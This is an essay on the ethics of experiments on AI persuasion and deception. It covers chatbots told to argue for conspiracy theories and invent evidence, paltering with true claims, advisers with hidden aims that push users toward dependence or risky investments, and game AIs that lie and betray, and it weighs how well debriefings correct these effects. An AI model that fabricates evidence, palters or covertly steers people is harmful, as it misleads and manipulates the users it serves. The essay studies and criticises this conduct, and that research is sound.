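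Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who gave ratings between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued either for the theory or against it. After up to ten messages, participants rated the theory again. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer systems have long since surpassed.

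| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Average change when it argued against the theory | Average change when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained to refuse almost nothing | 1,092 | −12.1 points | +13.7 points |
| Standard | 814 | −12.9 points | +11.9 points |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 818 | −11.2 points | +4.8 points |

These three experiments involved 2,724 Americans. A later version of the paper adds a fourth and brings the total to 3,996.

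In the first two experiments, the chatbot was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at refuting them, and OpenAI's safeguards made no measurable difference. In the first experiment, 8 per cent of those who heard the case for a theory became at least 40 points more confident in it, a much larger shift than the average. One participant went from 49 to 99 per cent sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and after the chat she was calling on everyone to stand up to people in power.

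People whose chatbot argued for a conspiracy theory also became slightly more inclined to believe in conspiracies generally. Their trust in AI rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale, more than among people whose chatbot argued against the theory, and they rated the chatbot's arguments higher than that group did.

### What an instruction to be truthful achieves

In the first two experiments, the researchers told the chatbot it could lie and invent evidence. In the third, they told it to persuade using only accurate arguments. An automated fact-checker scored the accuracy of the chatbot's claims. When it argued for a conspiracy theory, its claims averaged 70 out of 100 in the first experiment, 77 in the second and 90 in the third.

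The instruction worked partly because the model didn't really try to promote the theory in about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to. In many of these, it ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. Participants in these conversations became 14.4 points less confident in the theory. But even when the model did try, its effect was 67 per cent smaller than in the second experiment.

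Investigators who can answer their question with a truthful chatbot therefore have a strong reason to use one. These researchers could not use one throughout, because they wanted to know whether truth has an advantage over falsehood, and testing that requires a chatbot that is free to say false things.

Chatbots can use true statements to create a false impression, which the researchers call paltering. In the third experiment, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 8.2 points. A chatbot might correctly say that a government once ran secret experiments on its citizens, and leave the participant to conclude that it is running one now. A debriefing that corrects only false statements will have few to correct, and the participant may still believe the false conclusion.

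### The safeguards, from consent to correction

The first safeguard, the consent statement's warning about inaccurate information, was better than nothing. But commercial chatbots carry similar notices, and people who read them expect occasional mistakes, not a chatbot that somebody has told which side to take and allowed to make up evidence. Leaving these instructions out of the consent statement was probably deceptive by Krawczyk's test. Participants in the first experiment rated the chatbot that promoted conspiracies as no more biased than the one that refuted them, so the warning evidently didn't make them aware of these instructions.

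Even a more specific warning might not have protected their beliefs. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* (2026) describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public issues. Some were offered slanted AI suggestions for finishing their sentences, and their attitudes shifted in the direction of the slant. The team tried telling people about the bias before or after the task, but Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped". Investigators should still give a warning so that people can decide whether to take part, but they shouldn't count on it to limit the harm.

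The second safeguard was that participants knew they were talking with an AI. They weren't deceived by false identities, as people in the Zurich experiment were, so they had one less reason to be upset later. Knowing it was an AI doesn't seem to have made them wary, given how much their trust in AI rose.

The main safeguard was a two-stage debriefing. First, participants read on screen that the AI might have given false or misleading information, and they had to answer questions to show they understood. Then they entered a second chat with a new chatbot. The researchers gave it the whole earlier conversation, including the first chatbot's instructions, and told it to correct every false claim in detail in its opening message. Participants could reply up to ten times.

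Each participant therefore got a correction of the falsehoods she had actually heard, which a debriefing written in advance can't provide.

After the correction, participants on average believed their theory less than they had before the study. In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 17.7 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, it lowered belief by 14.6 points, to 3.2 points below. (The rises and falls don't add up exactly because the researchers estimated them with different statistical models.)

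This is only limited reassurance, because all three ratings came from one session, which lasted 26 minutes on average in the first experiment and 22 in the others. There was no later follow-up, so nobody knows what participants believed a week afterwards. Some of the fall may also be politeness, since people who have just confirmed that the AI misled them, and then read a detailed rebuttal, know which answer the researchers are hoping for.

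The researchers remeasured only belief in the chosen theory, so they could not tell whether the correction also reversed the increases in trust in AI and in the general tendency to believe conspiracy theories. Participants who closed the browser after the first chat did not receive the correction.

In the first experiment, the same retrained model that had just made false claims to participants also corrected them. When the researchers had this model argue against conspiracy theories, the fact-checker scored one in ten of its claims below 40. The model may have been more accurate in the debriefing, where the researchers instructed it to use verifiable facts, but it would have been safer to use a different model and have a person check a sample of the corrections.

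MIT's ethics committee deemed the studies exempt. If it relied on the exemption for harmless interventions, it assumed that lasting harm was unlikely, and that assumption depended mostly on the debriefing.

### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

Psychologists have known for half a century that people can accept a debriefing and still keep the false belief it corrected. In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (1975), Ross, Lepper and Hubbard gave 60 schoolgirls in one experiment and 144 female undergraduates in another an unfamiliar task, telling real suicide notes from fake ones. They told participants at random that they had done well or badly, then explained thoroughly that the scores were random. Participants who had been told they were good at the task still thought so afterwards, and observers who had watched both the test and the debriefing still thought so of them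 too.

The usual explanation is that people find their own reasons to believe what they are told. A student who hears that she is good at spotting real notes may remember that her friends confide in her, and she still has that memory after the score is withdrawn. A conversation with a chatbot gives people many chances to find such reasons. Before the chat in the conspiracy study, participants had already written down their own reasons for partly believing the theory.

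Ross and colleagues also found that participants' mistaken views of their own ability generally disappeared when the investigator both revealed that the scores were random and explained how beliefs can persist after the evidence for them is discredited. Later research has found similar results with other kinds of falsehood, and suggests that a vague debriefing does little.

Greenspan and Loftus (2022), in *What happens after debriefing?*, studied false memories of a video. In their first experiment, with 373 people, some participants still endorsed the misinformation when interviewed about a week later, despite an ordinary debriefing. A fuller debriefing explained how memory errors arise, and when it also named and described the false details, the effect of the misinformation disappeared. Participants also preferred the fuller debriefing, so offering it has little downside for investigators.

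Political falsehoods are harder to remove. Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, repeated an experiment with misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines. The misinformation raised vaccine hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points compared with a group that saw harmless content. Among people who received a standard debriefing before answering, hesitancy was still 8.4 points higher than in that group. The difference between the two figures could be due to chance, so the debriefing may have had no effect. Standard debriefings worked more reliably on non-political myths, such as the idea that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres.

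An investigator could therefore make her study safer by choosing a topic few people care much about, such as toilets, but she would then learn little about how well a chatbot can change minds about elections.

Clayton and colleagues then designed a better debriefing. Right after answering the questions about their beliefs, participants read a full fact-check and had to tick a box affirming that they had seen false information for research. In two experiments, with 2,789 and 1,983 people, this improved the accuracy of beliefs by more than two points on a seven-point scale, while the standard debriefing had no discernible effect. Part of the improvement may be superficial, since people who have just affirmed that a claim is false are unlikely to rate it as true on the next screen. Clayton and colleagues did not test whether the improvement lasted.

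### What remains after days, months or a year

A correction can seem to work and then fade. In one version of this, which psychologists call the sleeper effect, people remember a claim but forget that somebody refuted it. Follow-up studies can detect such fading, and the results so far are fairly reassuring.

In Greene and Murphy's *Debriefing works* (2023), readers of an Irish news site saw two invented stories about COVID-19 among four true ones. In the debriefing, the researchers showed each invented story again, said they had made it up and gave correct information on the subject. Among the 1,547 people who took part in a follow-up a week later, the average rating of how true the invented stories were had fallen from 28.9 to 20.6 on a scale from 0 to 100. These people also rated the debunked stories as less true than invented stories they were seeing for the first time. The debunked stories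 did not make people more likely to plan the behaviour the stories encouraged, so there was no sign of a sleeper effect.

The debriefing may not account for all of the fall in belief. Greene and Murphy debriefed everyone because they were unwilling to leave anyone misinformed during a pandemic. This was the right decision, but it left them with no comparison group, so other news during the week could have caused some of the fall. Only some of the 4,228 people who completed the original study came back, and they may have been unusually conscientious.

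In *Fool me twice*, Murphy, Loftus and colleagues (2020) contacted 630 people six months after they took part in a study with invented political news, and compared them with 474 new recruits. The returning participants were less likely than the new recruits to "remember" a fake story they had seen in the original study.

In *Unringing the bell*, Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024) found that debriefing reversed most false memories and beliefs about a childhood event. They told 123 adults that they had been lost in a shopping centre at the age of five, using details supplied by a relative, usually the participant's mother. After two interviews, 66 per cent either remembered the event or believed it had happened. Immediately after the debriefing, 14 per cent did, and three days later 12 per cent of the 101 who replied. Most of the remaining memories were of an event that people no longer believed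 had happened. Two participants may have been right about having been lost, since they seemed to recall it happening on some other occasion.

Greene and colleagues also describe an experiment by Oeberst and others that used more suggestive interviews and followed participants for a year. By then the investigators had fully debriefed everyone, but about a quarter still accepted or remembered an invented event.

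These researchers all planted a claim and then withdrew it, but none used an opponent that answered objections for ten messages and adapted its case to one person. No one yet knows whether beliefs formed that way come back after a correction. Emailing the conspiracy study's participants a month later could have begun to answer this.

### How an average can hide the people who stay misled

Reporting only average belief can hide people who are still persuaded after a debriefing. Suppose ten people are each 50 per cent sure of a false theory before a chatbot argues for it. If eight of them are at 40 per cent after the debriefing and two are at 90, the average is back to 50, which looks like a complete recovery even though two people left the study nearly certain that the theory is true.

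One of the false stories in Greene and Murphy's study claimed that programmers of the Irish contact-tracing app had worked for Cambridge Analytica, the company notorious for misusing Facebook data. At the end of the follow-up, just after the researchers had told everyone that all four stories were invented, 324 of about 1,500 people (21.6 per cent) still said they believed this one, compared with between 4.7 and 7.3 per cent for each of the other three. Greene and Murphy conclude that researchers who debrief carefully can study misinformation on sensitive topics knowing that they are avoiding harm. Their average results support this conclusion better than the responses to the Cambridge Analytica story do.

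The published figures from the conspiracy study allow a similar rough estimate. In the first experiment, belief ended an average of 5.83 points below its starting level, with a *t*-value of 6.50, which gives a standard error of 0.9 points (5.83 divided by 6.50). About 546 people heard the case for a theory, so the standard deviation was about 21 points (0.9 times the square root of 546). If individual changes followed a bell curve, 39 per cent of these people finished the study more confident in the theory than they had started, and more than a fifth, about 120 people, finished at least ten points more confident.

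These are estimates, and the real distribution may be lopsided. The chatbot also may not have misled all 120 people, since people rarely give the same rating twice and some ratings would have risen by ten points without any chat. To separate this ordinary variation from lasting damage, the researchers would have needed a control group that talked with a chatbot about something else and rated the theory at the same times. They could then have reported how many more people ended well above their starting point in the misled group than in the control group.

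Averages can also hide differences between groups. When Clayton and colleagues gave the debriefing earlier without otherwise improving it, it worked for Democrats but not for the sample as a whole.

Before analyzing the data, investigators can already identify participants whom the correction didn't help. The software has each participant's first and last belief ratings, so it can offer more help to anyone whose last rating is much higher than their first. But investigators should not keep people in the study until they give the right answer, because participants would soon learn to give it whether or not they believed it.

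### A chatbot that shifts moral judgements

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested whether a chatbot could change people's moral judgments, which are harder to check than the claims of conspiracy theories. They recruited 54 young adults at the University of Hong Kong and excluded one whose data were incomplete. Each of the other 53 rated eight situations, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes, then rated the situation again.

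In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the situation and tried to change the participant's rating. It argued for leniency if she had chosen a number above 5 and for strictness if she had chosen one below 5. In the other four, it chatted about neutral subjects, such as whether cats are better than dogs. Between 14 and 16 days later, 47 participants rated all the situations again.

| | Before the chat | Just after | Two weeks later |
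|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues conclude that the shifts lasted two weeks and even grew stronger, but the further changes after the first day were small enough to be chance. The evidence that the shifts lasted is also weaker than it appears from the table. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer a second time. Teng and colleagues checked for this using situations that participants had also rated above 5 but had not discussed. These ratings held steady during the five-minute chat, so the immediate effect looks real. Over the next two weeks, however, they fell significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered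 barely changed. The gap between the two must have narrowed, and some of the apparent persistence would have happened without any persuasion.

Another weakness of the comparison is that participants in the neutral rounds did not discuss the moral situation. Five minutes of thinking about it with an even-handed partner might have changed the ratings too.

The participants signed consent forms after learning the number of rounds, the length of the study and that the team would use their data only in anonymous form. They did not learn that the chatbot would try to change their judgements, and it was instructed never to reveal which way it was pushing. They found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that nobody noticed the persuasion, although asking participants directly would have been a better test. The experimenter in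 the laboratory could not understand Chinese, the language of the conversations, which gave participants some privacy but meant that she could not have stepped in if the chatbot had said something upsetting.

The paper describes no debriefing. If there was one, it presumably came after the second set of ratings, because telling participants earlier would have spoiled the measurement of how long the effect lasted. Psychology's rules allow such a delay, but it leaves any change in opinion uncorrected for as long as the investigator is measuring it. Two weeks may be acceptable for a half-point shift in opinion about a fictional manager, but, as Greene and Murphy recognised, it would not be for a belief about vaccines.

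### Why a value is harder to put back

In a debriefing, researchers can tell someone that the contact-tracing app had no connection with Cambridge Analytica, but they can't tell her that favouritism is really a 7.5 and that the chatbot misled her into rating it a 7. No fact-check could show that anything she now believes is false. The chatbot may not even have used a bad argument, since it was instructed to raise reasonable considerations, such as the pressure a person was under or whether the harm could be undone.

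It isn't obvious that the investigator should try to restore the old rating, either. People often change their moral views by talking to others, and the new judgement may be better. An investigator who argues the participant back to her original view is persuading her a second time, again towards a position the investigator has chosen. With a false belief, the investigator and participant can both appeal to evidence about which position is right.

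Even if adults are responsible for their own values, an investigator may still owe the participant something after correcting the facts. The chatbot appeared neutral but gave her only the considerations on one side, and she had no reason to allow for this. This is the process harm that Akbulut and colleagues describe, and it doesn't depend on whether her new view is worse.

The investigator can correct the participant's belief about the conversation. She can reveal that the chatbot had a goal and which way it was pushing, and show the participant her first and last ratings side by side. She can also add the considerations the chatbot left out and ask the participant to judge the case again. A participant who then keeps her new rating at least knows how she came to it. Nobody appears to have tested whether this works. The experiments with writing assistants suggest that it often may not, since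 people's attitudes stayed shifted after the researchers revealed the bias. An investigator who plans to change people's values therefore has less reason to rely on debriefing, and more reason to ask them beforehand whether they are willing to let a chatbot try.

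## Paid persuasion experiments that hide who or what is persuading

Like the young adults in Hong Kong, participants in most experiments on AI persuasion have agreed to join a study, and investigators usually pay them. Depending on the study, the investigators may hide whether the partner is a person or a machine, which answer it is steering participants toward, or that it is steering them at all.

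### A quiz with an unreliable partner

For *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues recruited 1,242 Americans through Prolific to take a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some people took the quiz alone, while others discussed every question in a chat with either another volunteer or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since surpassed. For each question, the software randomly assigned the chat partner to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

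The researchers told the quiz takers that their partner could be "another human participant or an AI" and that its input "may or may not be helpful". Both statements were true, so nearly all the deception came from the opponent.

Claude's instructions said that its partner had consented to the game and that lying was "part of the fun". The Zurich team gave its model a similar but false assurance. The assurance given to Claude was nearly true, although someone who reads that a partner may be unhelpful might expect ignorance rather than lies.

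| Partner | Correct answers when the partner argued for the right answer | Correct answers when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Another volunteer | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 per cent right. When Claude argued for the wrong answer, accuracy was 15.1 percentage points lower, about twice the drop with a human partner. In a follow-up with the Chinese model DeepSeek v3, the drop was 17.5 points.

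The quiz takers followed the models' wrong advice less as the quiz went on, but followed the right advice as much as before. They were easy to mislead at first despite a general warning, and they seem to have learned more from catching the AI's mistakes than from the warning.

### How much money the lies cost

Schoenegger and colleagues write that deceptive persuasion lowered quiz takers' earnings, but the loss was smaller than this suggests. Everyone received £5, and the 50 most accurate of the roughly 700 people who had a partner each received another £10. The number of bonuses was fixed, so when a misled person lost one, someone else received it.

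Most people received both good and bad advice. Averaging the two figures for Claude gives 68.8 per cent, hardly worse than taking the quiz alone. But the mix varied by chance. Someone Claude tried to mislead on seven questions could expect about 6.3 correct answers, compared with 7.4 for someone it tried to mislead on three. If the software chose between good and bad advice with equal probability for each question, about one person in six faced seven or more attempts to mislead them.

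The stakes were low in any case, since people with a partner had on average a one-in-fourteen chance of winning £10, which is worth about 70p. People who took the quiz alone competed for 25 bonuses among 180 people, a chance of about one in seven. Having a partner therefore halved a person's chance of a bonus on average, whether or not the partner lied, so a committee worried about fairness should have looked at the prize rules first.

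### Questions without an answer yet

Afterwards the researchers told participants who their partner had been and gave them the correct answers, except to the three or four forecasting questions in each quiz. Those questions were about events two weeks away, such as a rise in Tesla's share price, so the answers were not yet known.

The team looked up the outcomes on 24 February 2025, two weeks after the quiz, and could have sent them to all participants through Prolific. The paper mentions no such message, which would in any case have been a weak correction. If the partner had invented a reason to expect rain in Phoenix and it then rained, the participant would learn that her answer was right and might keep believing the invented reason. The researchers could have corrected more on the day of the quiz by revealing which way the partner had to argue and showing the real data it had received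 on recent trends.

This problem also occurs, in a milder form, with questions that have known answers. When Claude had to make someone doubt that Charles Darwin sailed on the Beagle, it said that his ship was the Endeavour and that the Beagle was Captain Cook's. When it had to defend "Luther" as the first name of the man who began the Reformation, it cited monastery records that listed him as "Brother Luther". A list of correct answers refutes Claude's conclusion about the name but doesn't address its claim about the monastery records.

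That hardly matters for Luther, but the DeepSeek follow-up included questions about conspiracy theories and investing, such as whether officials are hiding an effect of COVID vaccines on fertility, and whether gold has outperformed American shares over the last century. The researchers chose the financial questions partly because misconceptions about money can lead to poor investments with lasting consequences. By that reasoning, people who had just heard a case for gold should have received a rebuttal, like the individual corrections in the conspiracy study.

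### Silence about the partner

The experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* also set people and models to the same task. Participants in Britain rated a policy, such as abolishing the two-child limit on benefits, then discussed it by text and rated it again. The AI shifted opinions further than every group of humans it faced:

| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points on a 100-point scale |
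|---|---|
| Ordinary volunteers | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching on the AI that had beaten them | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, the AI raised the average gift by 17p and the canvassers by 6p. Participants gave up real money, but only a few pence, and it went to a real charity.

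The researchers withheld the partner's identity and did not ask participants to guess it. They explain only the second decision, saying that most participants had several conversations and the question could have affected the later ones. Presumably they withheld the identity so that a label would not influence the ratings. That justifies hiding which kind of partner each participant had, but not hiding that the partner could be a person or an AI. The researchers do not say in the main text whether participants knew of that possibility.

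The main text describes no debriefing either. Revealing the partner after a first conversation would have tipped off people who came back for more, a problem CICERO's team also faced with repeat opponents. The donation experiment didn't have this problem, because each person could join only once. The team could also have told everyone in September 2026, when it invited them to a follow-up survey. By then, the changes in opinion had faded substantially, regardless of who or what had caused them, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable. So if these participants still haven't been told, it has probably done them little harm.

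### Why persuasive models make more false claims

A participant may care less about who or what persuaded her than about whether she was told the truth. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and found that persuasiveness conflicted with truthfulness. Models persuaded best when they filled their messages with checkable claims. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27 per cent more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible.

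The instruction to use facts also made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made accurate claims 78 per cent of the time with other instructions, but only 62 per cent of the time with this one. In one experiment, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70 to 56 per cent. Perhaps a model that has to produce 25 factual claims in a conversation runs out of accurate ones.

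The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people. In one arm, Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. The researchers could not have known this beforehand, but anyone who now wants to tell a model to lie about ordinary politics has to explain what purpose the lies serve.

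In the conspiracy experiments, by contrast, the chatbot lost most of its ability to promote a theory when it had to be accurate. This is probably because of the topics. Both sides of a dispute about rent control have many facts to cite, while someone arguing that the moon landings were faked has very few.

The team used one model to extract 466,769 claims from the conversations and another, with access to web search, to rate their accuracy. The second model rated 19 per cent of the claims as inaccurate, about 89,000 in total or roughly one per conversation. The most persuasive conversations had six or seven inaccurate claims each.

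Participants "received a debrief", but the paper does not say whether it corrected any of these claims. The earliest debriefs can't have drawn on the fact-checking ratings, because the experiments began in December 2024 and the fact-checking in April 2025. A month after talking with GPT-4o, people retained between 36 and 42 per cent of the change in their opinions, although all had been debriefed. A debriefing of this kind therefore leaves much of the persuasion in place. This does not prove that people were still misinformed, since true claims can also change minds.

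The automatic ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (correlation 0.84), so a better correction was possible. An investigator could run the same software while the participant fills in the final questionnaire, then show her the claims it rated as false, with sources. The software would make some mistakes, but fewer than a debriefing that ignores what the model said. The 2026 experiments with debaters also used an automatic fact-checker, on conversations in which the AI made about 37 checkable claims.

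### An adviser with a hidden motive

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, 1,035 people each chose a question they might really ask an AI, such as whether to start investing or what to do about feeling lonely, and answered questions about their background, values and personality. GPT-4o then advised them, and in most conditions it had a hidden aim. Some aims were benign, while others served an imaginary company, for instance by making participants more dependent on the chatbot or encouraging risky investments. In some conditions, GPT-4o used participants' profiles to steer them.

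After the conversation, participants' ratings of a related belief had changed by an average of about 16 points on a 100-point scale, counting both increases and decreases. Some of this change would have happened without any manipulation.

The researchers say they treated the study as authorised deception. That label is generous, because their consent form told participants only that some details were left out, while the wording Miller and colleagues proposed tells them that some are misdescribed. A person who agrees to missing details has hardly agreed to an adviser that poses as helpful while working for someone else.

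Their other safeguards were better. They excluded self-harm and illegal activity, and at the end they told each participant what the AI's hidden aim had been and why they had concealed it. But because people chose their own questions, those who asked about loneliness may well have been lonely, and some of them met a chatbot that was trying to make them depend on it. The researchers measured beliefs only before the debriefing, so nobody knows whether it undid the effect.

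*Learning to Lie* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, applied the same idea to groups. The researchers gave teams of people an AI assistant without telling them that it was working against them. People expect an assistant on their own team to help, so withholding this information misleads them at least as much as hiding an adviser's motive. The assistant can also do harm through teammates, since one person who trusts it may persuade the others to trust it too.

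### Reviews that did not match the risks

| Study | What participants knew | What the researchers withheld | What participants learned afterwards | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoenegger and colleagues | The partner could be a human or an AI, and might not help | Which it was, and which answer it wanted | The partner's identity and the answers known by then | One ethics committee |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | They were taking part in research | Whether the partner was a human or an AI | No debriefing in the main text | Two bodies |
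| Hackenburg and colleagues | They might talk with an AI | The AI's instructions | A debriefing, content not described | Three bodies |
| *The Hidden Puppet Master* | They would talk with an AI, and the form was incomplete | The AI's aim | The aim and the purpose of the study | One review board |

The number of ethics reviews a study received seems to reflect how many institutions were involved and what each required, rather than how risky the study was. The study that secretly steered lonely people towards dependence did not have the most reviews. The number of institutions is only a rough guide, though, because Schoenegger and colleagues, who number forty and have affiliations from Purdue to Tübingen, relied on the committee of one lead author's institution.

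Readers cannot tell what any of the ethics committees examined. "Approved" may mean that a full committee debated the debriefing or that one person checked a form. Relying on one committee is sensible if it reviews the study well, and even three committees can all miss the same problem. MIT's committee deemed the conspiracy experiments exempt, although they exposed people to more serious falsehoods than most of the studies in the table. An ethics statement would be more useful if it specified the kind of review and whether the reviewers had seen the model's instructions and sample conversations.

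### What the concealment bought

Hiding the possibility that the partner was an AI would have gained the researchers almost nothing. Schoenegger and colleagues disclosed it to everyone in the same sentence and could still compare humans with Claude. The AI would have been hard to hide anyway, since about 91 per cent of the people who talked with Claude recognised it as one. So many people now expect an AI that 51 per cent of those with a human partner thought they had one too. Among the people with human partners, those who believed they were talking with an AI followed their partner's advice about as often as the rest. This comparison is small and beliefs were not randomly assigned, but it doesn't support the fear that disclosure would ruin the data.

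Investigators in the experiments with debaters and canvassers could therefore have told participants the true odds, as economists recommend. But the DeepSeek follow-up had no human persuaders, so telling its participants that their partner might be human would have been a lie.

The quiz had to hide whether the partner was arguing for the right or the wrong answer, because with only two options, a player who knew this would also know the correct answer. But the researchers could have told players that the partner would argue for the wrong answer about half the time. The vaguer wording they used, "may or may not be helpful", probably made the effect larger. A player who knows the odds are even should ignore which answer the partner recommends and judge only the arguments. The 15-point loss therefore measures how far Claude could mislead people who had a hint that their partner might mislead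 them but didn't know how often it would.

The case for concealment is strongest for *The Hidden Puppet Master*, which studies influence that people have no reason to suspect. Even so, the adviser had no hidden aim in some of its conditions, so the researchers could truthfully have told everyone that some advisers had one. The teams in *Learning to Lie* could have been given a similar warning if some of them had received an honest assistant. Warned people would be more wary, but the quiz suggests that there would still be plenty to measure. Researchers could run the warned version first. If they still needed to know what the warning changed, they could then hide the adviser's motive from only as many people as that comparison requires.

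## Public games in which players know the AI may lie

In a game, warning people that an AI may mislead them spoils nothing, because the point of playing is to catch the lies. Two free online games from 2026, RogueAI and So Long Sucker, show how much of the ethical problem such a warning removes. RogueAI is the detective game from the Italian science festival. In So Long Sucker, a computer version of a 1950s board game, members of the public played against three AI opponents.

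An earlier game of this kind drew far more people. In 2023 the Israeli company AI21 Labs opened "Human or Not?", a website where players chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. More than 1.5 million people played in the first month (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023). They guessed correctly in 68 per cent of all games, but in only 60 per cent of those with a bot. The bots used invented names, ages and jobs, and some made deliberate spelling mistakes. Unlike the Reddit users who encountered the Zurich accounts' invented identities, these players had come to the site to look for such deception.

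### Two chatbots, one of them free to lie

RogueAI's developers, from the University of Trieste and the Italian Institute of Technology in Genoa, ran the game at the festival for three days on a shared computer. Candussio and colleagues recorded 467 sessions, of which 415 ended with the player shutting off one of the two chatbots. Players chose the liar in 235 of these, or 56.6 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Players who used all eight questions were right 56.4 per cent of the time, so asking more questions did not seem to help. Those who accused a chatbot outright did worse than the rest (50.6 per cent compared with 60.2), though that difference could be due to chance.

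A simple statistical classifier, using only the style of the chatbots' replies, identified the liar in 75.6 per cent of the same sessions. The lying chatbot answered with a question three times as often as the truthful one and hedged in 30 per cent of its replies, compared with 17 per cent for the truthful one. Candussio and colleagues suggest that players ignored these clues.

The comparison favours the classifier, which had learned from hundreds of games in which it was given the right answer, while a visitor may have been playing for the first time. Simply choosing the chatbot that used fewer words was right 60.8 per cent of the time, only about four percentage points more often than people were. The clues may also be of little use for detecting lies in general. In all three scenarios, the developers had told the guilty chatbot to divert the conversation if the player asked about certain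 details of the crime, so the classifier may only have learned to recognise a chatbot that follows this instruction.

### A board game built on betrayal

So Long Sucker has four players, each with chips of one colour. They take turns placing chips on piles, and two chips of the same colour in a row capture the pile. A player who has to move but has no chips left is out, unless another player gives her some. Players may form any alliance and break it without penalty, and because only the last survivor wins, every alliance has to end.

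The project's report, *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, covers 605 completed games between 19 January and 19 February 2026. The human player won 535 of them (88.4 per cent), compared with the 25 per cent expected if all four players were equally good. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had won 70 per cent of the longest matches in earlier games between AIs, but its win rate against people was 3.7 per cent. One of its tricks in the AI games was to hold its allies' chips in an "alliance bank" and then declare the bank closed.

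The project attributes this result mainly to the AIs fighting one another. When an AI captured a pile, it destroyed another AI's chip 86 per cent of the time, and the human player could wait and finish off the survivors. The result does not show that people are good at spotting lies, and the project doesn't say that it does.

The AIs were also poor players. The developer, lout332, announced the game in *Which AI Lies Best?*, a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News. Commenters who tried it reported that the AIs congratulated one another on captures that had not happened, or told human players it was their first move when they had already made several.

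These mistakes make the project's count of misleading phrases hard to interpret. The project found 1,245 "gaslighting phrases" in the AIs' messages to people, including 1,000 uses of "as promised" and 205 of "look at the board". The report says the AIs wrote "as promised" just before breaking a promise or just after betraying an ally, but it doesn't describe any check of individual cases. An AI that kept its word could have used the same phrase, and "look at the board" may be good advice, so the count doesn't measure how often the AIs deceived anyone.

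### Consent through the rules of a game

The main objection to deception by the researcher is that people have not agreed to it. But people can agree in advance to hear some lies among many statements without knowing which ones are lies, as RogueAI's players do when they sit down to play. A researcher can therefore ask for consent honestly without giving away the truth.

Telling players that the AI may lie also addresses the economists' objection. If the operators have described the game truthfully, losing to an AI that lied gives a player no reason to doubt the next investigator's instructions.

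This kind of consent works only if players know the rules, and the developer of So Long Sucker did not make sure of that at first. One person who tried the game at launch complained that the site's explanation was too vague to play from, and the developer then added a section on how the game worked. Anyone who came through the forum had at least seen a headline about which AI lies best.

Players consent to lies by an opponent, but not to false information from the game itself. Another player placed a green chip on a green chip, which should have captured the pile, and nothing happened. The AIs then told the player that the lower chip was yellow. They may have been lying or confused, or the software may have shown the wrong colour, and the player had no way to tell which.

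RogueAI has a less visible version of this problem. Its operators promise that one of the two chatbots is truthful, but they can only instruct it to be. Language models sometimes make things up despite such instructions, and the paper reports no check of whether this chatbot's answers were true. If it made up a detail, the operators unintentionally misinformed the player about the rules.

### What the players were not told

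Players who know that an opponent may lie may still not know that they are taking part in research. RogueAI's paper, including its five appendices, contains no statement on consent, ethics review or minors, although it does declare that AI was used to help write it. It says players had "no prior training or instruction beyond the game rules", which may mean that nobody told them about the study. A sign beside the computer may have informed them, and a committee may have approved the project, but the paper records neither.

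Jannai and colleagues call "Human or Not?" a "social experiment that we released as a game", and they don't mention consent or ethics review either. The purpose of So Long Sucker seems to have changed over time. An earlier article with the same title reported only games between AIs and invited readers to play one themselves. A month later, a new report, labelled as research, used people's games as its main evidence. Asked at the launch whether an academic paper would follow, the developer said none was planned yet but expressed interest in collaborating on one. People who played that week may have had no way of knowing that they were contributing to a study.

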